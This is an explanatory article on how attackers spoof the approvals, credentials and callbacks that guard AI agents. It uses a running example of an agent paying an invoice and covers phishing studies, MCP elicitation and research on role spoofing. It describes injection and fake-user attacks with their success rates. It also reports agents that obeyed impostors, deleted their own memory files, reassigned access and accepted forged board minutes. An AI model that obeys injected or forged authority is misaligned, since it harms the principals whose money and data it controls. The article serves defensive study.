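# When attackers imitate the checks on AI agents: confirmations, callbacks and credentials

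## What does a verification step have to prove?

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools, such as a web browser, a mailbox, a payment service or a shell (a program that runs typed commands). Unlike a chatbot, which only writes text, an agent can send an email or make a transfer itself. It does so through accounts that belong to its principal, the person or organisation whose authority it uses. Because transfers and deletions are hard to reverse, developers usually have the agent stop for a check first. The check may be an approval prompt, which asks a person to allow or refuse the action, or a request for a password, a one-time code or a phone call. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found approval prompts of some kind in 15 of 21 agent systems, which made them the most common way to involve a person.

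Suppose Nora, who runs a small firm, asks her assistant, an AI agent with access to her mailbox and bank account, to pay a supplier's invoice of 4,800 euros. When the agent looks for the invoice in her mailbox, there is also an email from an attacker that gives a different account number for the payment. Before any money moves, a prompt appears on Nora's phone and she taps yes. Whether that tap protects her depends on what it proves and to whom.

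The verifier is the party or program that decides whether to accept a claim of identity or permission. The bank is the verifier when it asks for a code, and the software that runs the agent is the verifier when the agent waits for a yes. Nora also has to verify something, namely that the prompt really came from her agent, but a login procedure doesn't have to help her do that. NIST's *Glossary*, part of the 2025 digital identity guidelines of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines an authentication protocol as an exchange which demonstrates that the person logging in controls the right password, key or device. Under the same definition, the protocol may also show that person that the verifier is the intended one, but this is optional.

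Even a perfect login proves only who is making a request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authentication, which establishes identity, from authorization, which determines whether a party may take a particular action. A bank can be certain that a request came from Nora's agent and still not know whether Nora wanted this payment. The review uses "principal" more broadly than usual, to include sub-agents and tools as well as people, but it places the human user at the top as the source of legitimate authority. A check should be judged by whether it shows that this user authorized the action.

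### The confused deputy

Programs misused people's authority by mistake long before AI agents existed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler collected statistics on how people used the programming language, and the staff gave it permission to write files in its own directory so that it could save them. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

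The user had no right to write to the billing file, but the compiler did, and the user exploited that right by supplying the file's name. Hardy considered the obvious repairs and found them all inadequate. The compiler could not refuse every file outside the user's own directory, because people had good reasons to name such files, and banning the billing file by name would have left other sensitive files exposed. The code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when the compiler received the extra permission. Hardy concluded that the compiler "serves two masters", because it drew authority from both the user and the company and had no way to specify which authority it was using for a given write.

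Hardy's preferred solution is a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. Users would give the compiler a capability instead of a file name, and a user without access to the billing file would have no capability for it.

Nora's agent is in the compiler's position because it holds her logins and reads text written by strangers. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent that drives a browser is a textbook confused deputy, since it carries the user's open sessions and stored passwords into pages that anyone may have written. Prompt injection exploits this by placing text in material the agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025) gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs, and a candidate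 who hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that Hardy's kind of cure is available here. He compares the problem with SQL injection, an old attack in which a visitor types database commands into a web form. Programmers stopped most of these attacks by sending the visitor's input separately from the command, so that the database never treats the input as a command. A language model, however, receives instructions and data as one run of text, from which it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). Training it to favour instructions over data makes an attack less likely but doesn't rule it out. David C therefore calls these models an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises designers to limit what the system can do with fixed rules outside the model. His argument is based on how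 the models work, and he hedges it ("may never"), but designers have to plan for it being right. If a well-placed sentence can always turn the model, payments need a check that the sentence can't affect. An approval prompt can be such a check, but a "reply yes to continue" in the agent's own chat window mostly isn't, because the agent both writes the question and reads the answer there.

### Ceremonies

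A security protocol is a fixed exchange of messages between computers. Engineers have good methods for proving things about protocols, but the proofs usually don't cover what happens beyond the screen. In 2007, Carl Ellison proposed extending them to what he called a ceremony, a protocol that counts people as participants alongside the machines. The links between participants then include screens, conversations and objects that pass from hand to hand. According to the abstract, reproduced in Shostack + Friends' *Ceremony Design and Analysis* (2007), "What is out-of-band to a protocol is in-band to a ceremony". Out-of-band here means outside the channel under analysis. An out-of-band check uses a different channel from the one that carried the request, such as a phone call about an email.

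This changes when a system counts as broken. A protocol analysis may establish that a one-time code reached the bank unaltered. But if Nora read the code aloud to a caller posing as the bank, the ceremony failed even though the protocol worked. Later researchers have included people in the formal model. In *User Identification Procedures with Human Mutations* (2025), the participants are both technical systems and humans, and human actions are labeled. A normal action is one that the ceremony prescribes, and an error is an unwanted departure from it with no particular goal. An analyst can then study what happens when every machine works correctly but a person makes an error.

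People also bring abilities to a ceremony, such as recognising someone they know. *Evolving Bitcoin Custody* (2023) contrasts these with human weaknesses listed by Carlos and Price, including limited memory, limited attention and a lack of security knowledge. It also repeats their advice to designers, including that they should not give users an unfeasible task or rely on them to authenticate strangers or digital objects. Both points apply directly to approval prompts. A prompt that requires Nora to spot a wrong account number from memory goes against both.

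### Five questions for any check

Recent work on agents has tried to say exactly when an approval is worth having. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, give a test in two parts. Someone who has taken over the agent must be unable to produce the approval, and the approval must commit to exactly the action that then runs. Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, names the goal consent integrity: the person sees the real action, and only this action runs under the approval. Weng splits it into four conditions, one of which is a trusted path, a channel between a person and a trusted program that other software can neither imitate nor answer. Both works stop short of the person's mind. Weng guarantees a faithful display and leaves comprehension to later studies, while Kodathala and colleagues exclude the case of a human who knowingly approves a harmful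 action that the display describes truthfully. Ellison's approach would not let them off so lightly, and with the person put back in, there are five things to ask of a check:

1. Is the request from the real agent or service?
2. Is the answer from the principal?
3. Does the person see the real action?
4. Does the approval cover only that action?
5. Did the person notice and understand?

The questions are separate because a check can do well on one and badly on another. A one-time code sent to Nora's phone is decent evidence that someone with her phone took part. But Kodathala and colleagues point out that the code doesn't show which action it approves, and an attacker can pass it along to support a different one.

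Checking that an answer comes from the principal is easier to get wrong than it looks. A second check is valuable only if it relies on something the attacker cannot reach. Kodathala and colleagues retell two cases from *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week exercise in which researchers attacked working agents. In one, an agent about to carry out a destructive reset asked twice for confirmation. Both confirmations came from the person who had requested the reset, in the same conversation, and that person was not the owner. The second request added nothing, because anyone who could answer the first could also answer the second. In the other case, two agents rightly distrusted an email, but then tried to verify the owner through the owner's account, which might have been hijacked. Logins can fail in the same way. If Nora types a password and a one-time code into one fake page, the attacker gets both,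 and against that attacker two factors protect her no better than one.

Payment law limits the scope of an approval more strictly than most agent software does. European rules for remote payments require the bank to tie the payer's authentication code to the amount and the payee, to show the payer both, and to void the code if either changes. This kind of technical link, called binding, makes an approval or login valid only for one action, session or website. An approval that names only a tool or a session isn't bound to a specific action, so an agent can use it for a different one.

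The question about noticing and understanding is the hardest to solve by engineering. One difficulty is volume. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* describes users who face dozens of prompts in a single coding task and turn into "OK-button machines". Another difficulty, which would remain even with one prompt a day, is that the information a person needs to judge an action may not be in the action at all, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) observes. A prompt can show Nora every digit of the destination account number, but nothing on the screen shows that the account isn't her supplier's.

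### What the attacker can do

Saying that a check "works" means little without saying which attackers it works against. Three capabilities matter here, and an attacker may have any one without the others.

The easiest capability for an attacker to get is writing text that the agent reads. Anyone who can send Nora an email has it. Irshad and colleagues assume an attacker who controls page text, including text hidden from human visitors, and may run a whole website, but cannot change the user's typed instruction, the agent's code or the browser's own buttons and menus. Weng and Kodathala and colleagues assume a stronger attacker, who already controls everything the agent does and writes. An injection that fully succeeds gives the first attacker much of what the agent can reach, so the gap between the two is smaller than it seems.

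Imitating a person or a service is a different skill from injecting text. The attacker may pose as the bank or the agent to deceive Nora, or as Nora to deceive the agent. Some attacks combine imitation with injected text, as in role spoofing, where outside text passes for a message from the user. But an attacker can fake a bank page or imitate a voice on the phone without access to anything the agent reads.

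An attacker who relays messages between two honest parties doesn't need to write persuasive text or forge answers. This attacker is called a man in the middle, and each party mistakes him for the other. *Keep Your Enemies Close* (Drimer and Murdoch, 2007) credits the classic illustration to Conway. Someone who doesn't know the rules of chess challenges two grandmasters by post and sends each one's moves to the other. This player will either beat one of them or draw with both.

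Drimer and Murdoch showed that the trick works on bank cards. In their scenario, a diner puts a card into a restaurant's fake terminal, sees a charge of $20 and enters the PIN. The terminal relays the exchange to an accomplice at a jeweller's, who uses it to buy a $2,000 diamond ring. They built the equipment and tested it on the British card system of the time, and it worked without breaking any cryptography. The card was genuine, the PIN was correct, and the diner was present and willing to pay. But the fake terminal hid the true amount and payee, so the diner's approval of the meal was used to authorise the ring.

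Relaying therefore defeats some checks that stop plain imitation. If the bank asks for a response that only Nora's device can compute, an impostor who merely looks like Nora can't produce it. A relaying attacker lets Nora's device compute it and forwards the result to the bank. Some login methods block this by making the response useless to any site but the real one, which is called phishing-resistant authentication.

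Nora's 4,800 euros can go astray at each of the five questions, and different capabilities are enough in each case:

| Question | How it can fail for Nora | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Is the request from the real agent or service? | A page that looks like her bank's asks her to confirm the invoice, and she types her code into it. | Imitation, plus relaying if the code has to reach the real bank in time |
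| Is the answer from the principal? | The email contains a line that passes for Nora's own go-ahead, and the agent pays without asking her. | Text the agent reads |
| Does the person see the real action? | The prompt names the supplier and 4,800 euros, while the payment behind it goes to the attacker's account. | Text the agent reads, if the agent writes the prompt |
| Does the approval cover only that action? | Nora approves a payment to the supplier's true account, and the account number changes before the bank receives the order. | Text that redirects the agent after the approval, or a position between Nora and the bank |
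| Did the person notice and understand? | The prompt truthfully shows the attacker's account number, and Nora, who has never learned her supplier's, taps yes. | Text the agent reads |

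## Can a person tell a real request from a fake one?

While the agent is working on the invoice, Nora gets a message in her chat window that her bank session has expired and she should enter her password to continue. The session may really have expired, and the agent needs her to log in again. But the wording may also have come from a tool the agent called, or the attacker's email may have led the agent to ask. The message would look the same on her screen in all three cases.

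A person can't tell a real request from a fake one by reading it more closely, because a chat window displays whatever the software behind it passes along, and an attacker can copy the name, logo and tone of a genuine request. If the person asks the agent whether it sent the message, an attacker who controls the agent also controls the reply. That attacker can also make the agent display a secret phrase agreed in advance, because the agent has to hold the phrase in order to display it. Proof of origin has to come from outside the text, for example from a part of the screen that neither the agent nor its tools can write to.

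An agent that occasionally asks for passwords makes matters worse, because its user gets used to answering. Suppose Nora's agent needs her password twice a month, and an attacker sends her one fake request a year. Then 24 of the 25 requests are real, so answering is the right choice 96 percent of the time, and it gets the invoice paid. If the agent never asked for secrets in the chat, the fake would be the only such request all year, and Nora could refuse it under a fixed rule without having to judge whether it was real. Approvals are harder because an agent that can move money has to ask for some of them, so Nora needs a reliable way to tell where those requests come from.

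### What people look at

Researchers studied this problem on the web long before people used AI agents. In *Why Phishing Works* (2006), Dhamija, Tygar and Hearst tested how well people recognise phishing sites, which are fraudulent copies of real websites. The participants, 22 university students and staff, judged 7 real and 12 fake websites in random order. They then saw a final site that triggered a browser warning about its security certificate. They knew they were looking for fakes, so they probably did better than people who are busy with something else.

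On average, the participants judged 11.6 of the 19 sites correctly, an error rate of about 40 percent. Five of them relied only on page content, such as logos, layout and working links, and never looked at the address bar. They had the five lowest scores, between 6 and 9, below the average of 9.5 expected from random guessing. When the certificate warning appeared, 15 of the 22 participants clicked "OK" without reading it.

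The most successful fake was a copy of the Bank of the West's homepage, with two v's in place of the w in its address. It fooled 20 of the 22 participants, including a customer of the bank who had expert security knowledge and used all of the browser's security signs. Those who fell for it were more confident (4.2 on a five-point scale) than the two who didn't (3.0). Six participants clicked on a security company's seal, which opened a genuine page about the real bank's certificate rather than the fake site. A "verify this request" link inside a message to Nora would have the same weakness, because whoever wrote the message also chose the link.

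Another fake, a PayPal page, imitated the browser's own frame, including the address bar and security signs, and about four in five participants believed it. Participants also mistook a real page for a fake one. The page, from the broker E*Trade, had a plain design and a web address that belonged to another company, and 77 percent rejected it.

One participant got 18 of the 19 sites right. He opened a second browser window, typed in the addresses by hand and compared the pages he reached with the ones in the study. One person is weak evidence, but the method makes sense because it doesn't rely on anything the suspicious page supplies. Nora could do the same with the message about her expired session by ignoring it and opening her bank's own app.

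Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007), in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, studied people who were not looking for fakes. Several banks at the time used a version of Nora's secret phrase called a site-authentication image. The customer chose a picture, and the bank's website displayed it above the password field at every login. The bank told customers not to log in if the picture was missing. The researchers had 67 customers of one such bank do small banking tasks in a Harvard classroom, 28 using their own accounts and 39 playing a fictional customer. Software on the laptop altered the pages so that the connection looked less safe with each task, although it stayed secure throughout.

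| What the customer saw | Customers who still logged in | Of these, with their own accounts |
|---|---|---|
| No browser signs of an encrypted connection | 63 of 63 | 27 of 27 |
| A maintenance notice in place of the chosen image | 58 of 60 | 23 of 25 |
| A full-page browser warning in place of the login page | 30 of 57 | 8 of 22 |

The totals shrink because the researchers dropped anyone whose behaviour they couldn't confirm. The last three they dropped all used their own accounts and reported entering their passwords, but the software had recorded no password. If those three actually didn't enter them, the figure in the bottom right corner would be 8 of 25. Every participant also saw the clues in the same order, so it's unclear how much of the warning page's greater effect came from the two clues before it. Still, a page that blocks the way seems much harder to overlook than a missing picture.

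Motivation mattered somewhat, as customers who used their own accounts were more careful than the role players. But the researchers had told 20 of the role players that their character was worried about his password, and they were no more careful than the rest. Lee and Bauer, in *Studying the Effectiveness of Security Images in Internet Banking*, object that the study took place in a classroom with student participants. This is fair, since 61 of the 67 were students and a university room may feel safer than home. In their own experiment, however, they found that habituation, payment and security priming made no difference to how well the images worked.

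Even a customer who always checks for the image isn't safe, because a man in the middle can fetch it from the real bank and display it, as Schechter and colleagues point out. One of their participants ignored the browser warning and then entered his password because he saw the proper image, so relying on the image helped lead him to disregard the warning, which was the better safeguard.

Both experiments are nearly twenty years old. Browsers have changed since then, and the percentages shouldn't be applied to AI agents. The difficulty carries over, though, because a sign that an attacker can copy gives people little help, and people seldom notice when a sign is missing. Fake requests are probably harder to spot in a chat window than in a browser, because individual messages have no address bar.

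### A channel that other software cannot imitate

People who shared computers faced an early version of this problem. A program could display a fake login screen, wait for the next user and collect the password. One defence is the secure attention key, a key or key combination that only the operating system handles. On Windows it is Ctrl+Alt+Delete. When a user presses it, the real system takes over the screen, and a fake login screen can't prevent that. The user doesn't have to judge whether the earlier screen looked right, because they start the exchange with the real system themselves.

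For this to work, the operating system has to receive the keystrokes before any other program does and be free of the attacker's software. Nora also has to press the keys when nothing on the screen tells her to. The bank study gives reason to doubt that people will do this, since someone who accepts a maintenance notice in place of a picture may well accept a login screen that skips the usual key combination.

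A secure attention key only gets the person to the right program. A full trusted path also has to carry the request and the answer safely, so it needs an area of the screen that other software can't draw on and a form of input that other software can't produce. The second requirement is hard to meet when the agent works by moving the mouse and typing, because the agent can click an ordinary approval button on the same desktop. The answer has to come through something the agent can't operate, such as a system dialog that ignores simulated clicks, or Nora's phone if the agent doesn't control that too.

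Verifying a request is harder if Nora's agent runs on a company's servers and reaches her through a browser tab. Pressing Ctrl+Alt+Delete proves that Windows controls her screen, but not that the tab is genuine. To extend the trusted path to the remote service, a program on her own device has to check the service's identity cryptographically and display the result where the service can't alter it. The browser's address bar does roughly this, since a web page can't change the site name in the real bar. Yet most participants in the 2006 study were fooled by a page with a fake address bar drawn on it. A trusted path can be technically sound and still fail because people can't tell it from an imitation. Passkeys avoid this problem for logins because the device, rather than the person, checks the address.

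### Requests from tool servers

Nora's agent may reach her mailbox, accounting software and bank through separate programs. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used open standard for such connections. Developers download its main software libraries close to half a billion times a month, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement. In MCP, the client is the application that connects the agent to its tools, and the servers are the programs that offer those tools. When a server needs something from the user in the middle of a job, such as a missing detail or a confirmation, it can send a request through the client. MCP's developers call this elicitation.

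The June rules in Model Context Protocol (2025) said that servers "must not" use elicitation to request sensitive information. They also recommended, using the word "should", that clients make clear which server was asking. The ban created a problem for some honest servers, which needed a password or an API key (a secret that lets one program use another). A Model Context Protocol proposal warned that, without a standard alternative, servers would resort to insecure practices such as collecting API keys through forms.

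*ADR-006*, a design note for a tool server that works with the file-storage software Nextcloud, describes another workaround, in which a tool returned its sign-in link as plain text. The user had to copy the link into a browser and then repeat the original request by hand. People who use such a tool get used to following login links that appear in a chat.

The November 2025 version of the specification, Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2025), gives servers two ways to ask a user for information. Form mode collects ordinary information inside the client. URL mode sends the user to an outside web page, and what she types there doesn't pass through the client or the language model. The specification now requires URL mode for passwords, access keys and payment credentials, while servers may still use a form to ask for a name or an email address. URL mode is an improvement because a secret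 that never enters the agent's context can't leak from there. But it protects Nora's password only from the agent, so a thief who controls the web page would still get it.

The July 2026 version allows servers to request input only while they are processing a request from the client. Earlier versions only recommended this, and the protocol's data layer did not enforce it, according to the proposal behind the change, Model Context Protocol's *Require Server requests to be associated with Client requests*. In the new design, a server can't start the exchange. It answers the client's call by stating that it needs input, and the client gathers the answers and sends the call again with them attached. This rule is stronger than the ban on asking for secrets because a client can apply it without trusting the server.

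The Model Context Protocol's release candidate notes (2026) say that "a user is never prompted out of nowhere", and that every such request traces back to something that users "(or their agent)" started. Including the agent leaves a gap. If the attacker's email leads Nora's agent to call a tool on a dishonest server, that server may ask her for input without breaking the new rule. Older connections leave a smaller gap, because a client can fall back to an earlier version of the protocol when a server doesn't support the new one, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation for TypeScript developers. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) says the company was still rolling out support across its own products on the day of the release.

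The new design also makes it easier for tools to send requests, so people will probably see more of them. Inian Parameshwaran, head of product at the database company Supabase, welcomed the design in the release announcement because Supabase's tools can now ask users to confirm the cost of a new project, or a query that would delete data, before acting. Such confirmations are sensible, but they add to the genuine requests among which a fake can go unnoticed.

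### What the client can enforce

A dishonest server can ignore a "must not", and a client has trouble catching it. MCP forms may contain text, numbers, yes-or-no choices and selections from a list, but no field type marks a secret, so a username field and a password field are both just text to the client. The client could search the labels for suspicious words, but the server chooses the labels and can avoid those words.

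The client has more control over what happens on Nora's own device. It can identify the server behind a request from the connection, regardless of the message's content, and show her which one it is, though this doesn't show whether the server is honest. The client can discard a request that doesn't belong to a current call, and it must always let her decline. Before it opens a web page, it must display the full address and get her consent, and it must open the page in a way that prevents both the client and the language model from reading what she types. The specification also recommends highlighting the domain, the part of the address that identifies the site, and warning about suspicious addresses. Agent Client Protocol, a related standard for the link between an agent and the application its user sees, imposes similar duties for requests from the agent itself. These protections hold against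 a dishonest server as long as the attacker hasn't taken over the client.

Nora still has to decide whether the address is the right one. *Why Phishing Works* gives little reason to expect that she will judge correctly, and *Deceit and Deception*, a large user study, found that deceptive addresses could still get high authenticity ratings if they matched the page's content. Tool servers make the task harder. Nora knows her bank's address, but the correct address for an invoicing tool may belong to a small company she has never heard of, much like the genuine E*Trade page that most participants rejected. She may also be unable to type the address herself, because the link can contain a reference to the pending request.

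The rules on elicitation also don't cover everything a server can show the user. A tool call returns ordinary text from the server, which the agent may repeat in the chat. If that text includes a request for a password, the request never passes through elicitation, and nothing in particular would make the client block it. Servers can now also supply pictures and buttons through MCP Apps, an official extension in the July 2026 release. It lets a server provide an interactive page, which the client displays in a sandboxed frame. The client can review these pages in advance, and actions that start in them go through the same consent process as other tool calls. The sandbox separates the page's code from the rest of the application, but it doesn't restrict what the page looks like.

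MCP doesn't prescribe how a client should present elicitation, so the client's designers could reserve a fixed area, which neither chat text nor a server's page can cover, for genuine requests. They could then tell users that a request for a secret anywhere else is fake. That would give Nora something close to a trusted path inside the application. She would still have to notice when a request appears in the wrong place, which the bank customers were bad at, but one place is easier to learn than the correct address of every service.

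A request can be malicious even when it leads to a genuine page at the correct address. The MCP specification describes an attacker who starts a request at a legitimate server and tricks another user of that server into completing it. The victim thinks she is connecting her own account, but the server attaches her permission to the attacker's account. Checking the address can't protect her, and her own client may never see the request. The server has to confirm that the person who opens the page is the one who started the request, for example by comparing the account logged in to the browser with the account behind the MCP connection. Device-code phishing and consent phishing, two attacks on ordinary logins, also use genuine login pages to trick their victims.

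A person may never see the server's question. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation for Python developers, a client that is itself an agent may ask the user or generate the response automatically. An "accept" from Nora's client may therefore mean that she read the request and agreed, or that her agent answered for her.

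## Can an agent tell who said yes?

When Nora taps yes or types "go ahead", her answer may reach the agent as text. The agent's language model then has to work out whether the words came from Nora or from the invoice email, a web page or a tool.

All of these reach the model in a single run of tokens. The software around the model adds markers that show where each message begins and its role, such as user, tool or model. These markers are special tokens that only this software can insert. If an email contains characters that spell out a marker, the software converts them into ordinary text tokens. A person might not be able to tell them from a real marker, but the model receives different input.

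To identify who sent a passage, a model only needs to find the last genuine marker and read the role after it. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) proved in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that even a two-layer model can follow this rule. However, ordinary training data also rewards easier rules. A model can guess the role from the content, since short requests usually come from users and blocks of structured data from tools. It can also rely on anything that resembles a marker, real or fake. When nobody fakes a role, all of these rules give the same answer, so training does little to favor the right one, and role spoofing exploits the others.

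In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found direct evidence that models use style to judge where a passage came from. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to recognise the role the model assigns to a passage. The training text was identical for every role and only the markers differed, so the probes couldn't learn from the wording. When the researchers marked real user messages as tool output, the probes in the four open models tested still rated them 76 to 88 percent likely to be the user's, and never more than 20 percent likely to be a tool's.

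Simply stating that the user wrote a passage had a similar effect. Ye and colleagues hid the same command in web pages 1,000 times, varying the text around it, and measured how often an agent leaked a file. The attack succeeded 2 percent of the time when the command registered least strongly with the model as user text, and 70 percent when it registered most strongly. Some of the surrounding text may have been more persuasive for other reasons, but the pattern also held among versions that all claimed to come from the user. An email saying that Nora has approved a payment may therefore affect the model much as her own approval would.

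### Obeying a fake user

Edelman and colleagues measured how much an attacker can gain from this confusion. They first used AgentDojo, a public test environment in which agents do simulated office work and attackers try to divert them. For each model, they drew more than a hundred random pairs of a user task and a malicious task. In the control runs, the real user asked for the malicious task after the agent finished the user task. In the other runs, the request appeared in a tool result, written to look like a message from the user. Dividing the success rate in these runs by the rate in the control runs shows how often agents obeyed the fake user relative to the real one.

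| Model | Ratio of fake to real | Carried out for the real user | Carried out for the fake user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.1% | 34.8% | 22.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.9% | 65.5% | 43.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.6% | 66.6% | 61.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2% | 49.8% | 47.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.3% | 46.9% | 45.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 103.6% | 28.6% | 29.7% |

The ratio can exceed 100 percent because the two rates come from separate runs, and the second can be higher than the first. For Opus 5 the difference is about one percentage point, which is within the margin of error. Edelman and colleagues doubt that the model follows injections more than it follows users. More likely, it treated the two about the same.

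The ratio measures how much a model confuses who is speaking, not how dangerous the model is. Opus 5 has the worst ratio in the table, yet it left about 70 percent of the injected tasks undone because it rarely carried out such tasks, whoever asked. Sonnet 5 has a much better ratio but carried out more of them. A model's reluctance to do suspicious things is useful protection, but it doesn't help when a request looks normal, as a request to pay an invoice does.

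The second setting tested this kind of request. It used 24 everyday tasks, written by Claude Opus 5, that involved bank accounts, documents, calendars, email and climate control. The researchers drew the user's task and the attacker's task from the same pool, so only the source of a request made it an attack. Some tasks would do real harm if an attacker requested them, such as wiring an invoice total to an outside account. The attack succeeded in 100 percent of runs against GPT-5.4, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and in more than 98 percent against Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Its lowest success rate was 72.5 percent, against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

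These figures assume that the attacker's text reached the model unchanged, but many tools escape outside text, rewriting characters that could pass for layout. Edelman and colleagues repeated the AgentDojo test with escaping for two of the models. With the environment's default data format, the ratio for GPT-5.4 fell to 86.6 percent and the attack on Opus 5 failed. With another common format, the ratios were 82.6 percent for GPT-5.4 and 83.6 percent for Opus 5. Escaping is worth having, but how well it protected Opus 5 depended on the data format, which a developer could easily choose for unrelated reasons.

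A developer might also give the agent a standing instruction, such as never to accept an approval it finds in an email. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, give reason to doubt that this is reliable. They gave 14 open models harmless instructions that contradicted each other and varied only how each one arrived. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, the models followed a policy less often when it was placed first in the operator's official message than when the same text appeared in a labelled user message. This held for every model, with gaps of 6 to 49 percentage points. The models also rarely mentioned the conflict, so Nora probably wouldn't hear about it. When they followed one of two conflicting instructions, a keyword search found a warning or hedge in at most 2.92 percent of the replies. The largest model tested had 122 billion parameters,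 and stronger ones may do better.

### Training and detection

Training a model on examples of one attack can make it vulnerable to another. Edelman and colleagues trained tiny models on artificial conversations in which users and tools drew on the same vocabulary with different frequencies. The training imitated the usual stages, with mostly unmarked text first and properly marked conversations second. After these two stages, the models resisted fake markers but fell for misleading content, such as user-like text in a tool message. A third stage trained them to ignore misleading content. They learned this well but began to fall for fake markers, and an attack that combined both cues worked before and after this stage. The third stage had pushed the models to rely on layout, but none of its examples contained a fake marker, so the models had not learned to distinguish fake markers from real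 ones.

Qwen3.5-27B, a full-sized open model, showed the same weakness when the researchers asked it whether a given passage came from a tool. At first it failed every test with misleading content or fake markers. After training against misleading content, it answered correctly in all new tests of that kind, but still failed every time when the fake markers imitated its own format. Training against fake markers fixed those failures but left misleading content as effective as before. Among commercial models, Gemini 3.6 Flash hardly ever fell for misleading content alone but did fall for fake markers, while GPT-5.4 was more vulnerable to content, although these results depended on how the researchers worded the question. A good score against familiar injections may therefore be a poor guide to how a model will handle the next kind. Edelman and colleagues accept that developers may train this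 particular weakness out of future models, but they consider that a brittle solution.

They propose a detector. The software that runs the model inserts the role markers, so it has the true role of every message. It needs to find out which role the model has assigned and raise an alarm when the two differ. Asking the model for that role worked until the attacker's text also included instructions on how to answer. With that addition, asking Gemma 4 31B exposed almost none of the attacks, and asking Qwen3.5-27B exposed a quarter.

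The researchers then turned to probes like those of Ye and colleagues, which read the model's internal activity rather than its answers. They trained the probes on conversations made of random tokens so that the probes couldn't rely on meaning or style. If a probe detects that the model is treating any part of a tool result as something other than tool output, it flags the whole result, so an attacker can't hide a forgery by surrounding it with harmless text. On both models, the probes could catch more than 99 percent of the attacks with no false alarms.

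This is a strong result, but the test included only about 2,150 clean conversations. Even with no false alarms among them, the true rate could be as high as one in 700, which would be noticeable on a busy agent. An attacker with a copy of the model could search for wording that fools the model but not the probe, which is a harder test than a set of attacks prepared in advance. The company that runs the model has to install the detector, because Nora can't see inside the model. The detector recognises only role spoofing. An email that says it is from "your supplier" and announces a new account number doesn't pretend to be from Nora, so there is no false role to detect.

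### Copied names and forged documents

Agents have also accepted false authority without any imitation of markers. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise in which an agent twice asked the wrong person to confirm a reset. Twenty researchers tried to mislead agents that had email accounts, a shell and access to the chat service Discord. One researcher changed their display name to that of an agent's owner. In the channel where the two had already talked, the agent noticed that the account's permanent user ID had not changed and refused to obey. In a new private channel, without the earlier conversation, it accepted the name. It then followed the impostor's instructions to delete the files that held its memory and settings and to reassign administrative access.

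Discord user IDs stay the same across channels, so comparing the sender's ID with the owner's would have exposed the impostor both times. The agent made this comparison only once, and nothing outside the model forced it to check every time. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's ID into the agent's instructions, but they call this a partial remedy because agents also work across services that offer no stable ID. The model would also still have to apply the instruction each time. Later, a researcher impersonated the owner in the same way and reported a made-up emergency about a named person, and the agent emailed the accusation to its contacts.

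Some forgeries failed. Several researchers had tried to pose as the owner before one succeeded, and an agent in the same exercise rejected more than 14 variations of a message with fake administrator tags. But one researcher persuaded an agent to keep its rules for the Discord server in an online document that the researcher could edit. When harmful rules later appeared there, the agent followed them and removed people from the server.

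A forged document also fooled the agents in The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025). Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had installed the machine in the newspaper's office, where an agent called Claudius ordered stock and set prices. A second agent, Seymour Cash, supervised Claudius as chief executive. A reporter posted false minutes of a board meeting that suspended Seymour's authority and all for-profit sales. Claudius warned Seymour that this "appears to be a fraud attempt", and Seymour demanded that one of several named people confirm the meeting. After the two agents discussed it further, Seymour accepted the minutes anyway, and everything in the machine became free. In an earlier round, Claudius had set all prices to zero because a journalist cited an invented company rule.

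We can't tell from the trial how often such forgeries succeed. The journalists were trying to break the system, and Anthropic said the model had fewer guardrails than the ones its customers use. Anthropic and Andon Labs also suspected that the long history of messages had made it easier for Claudius to lose track of its goals. Even so, the agents recognised the forgery and asked for the right evidence, but they failed because they could change the prices without it.

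Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a similar failure in the company's own offices, during a vote on a name for the chief executive agent. A staff member told Claudius, without evidence, that everyone in their part of the organisation had voted for one name. Claudius believed this and, after a further suggestion, announced that a human employee had been elected as the actual chief executive.

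### Servers that don't check the caller

Even if the model can identify exactly who is speaking, the tools it calls may not be able to. Suppose Nora logs in to her accounting server once, and the server keeps the login so that her agent can use it. If the server doesn't check where later calls come from, any other program that can reach it can also act with Nora's permission, so an attacker doesn't need her password. This is another example of the confused deputy, with the server in the role of Hardy's compiler.

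Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, looked for this weakness in 6,137 MCP servers. Their program traced the code from an incoming call to any sensitive operation and checked whether the server verified the caller's authorization along the way. In unclear cases, it also ran the tool. It classed 2,846 servers, or 46.4 percent, as insecure because they either did not verify the caller's authorization or relied on one from an earlier call.

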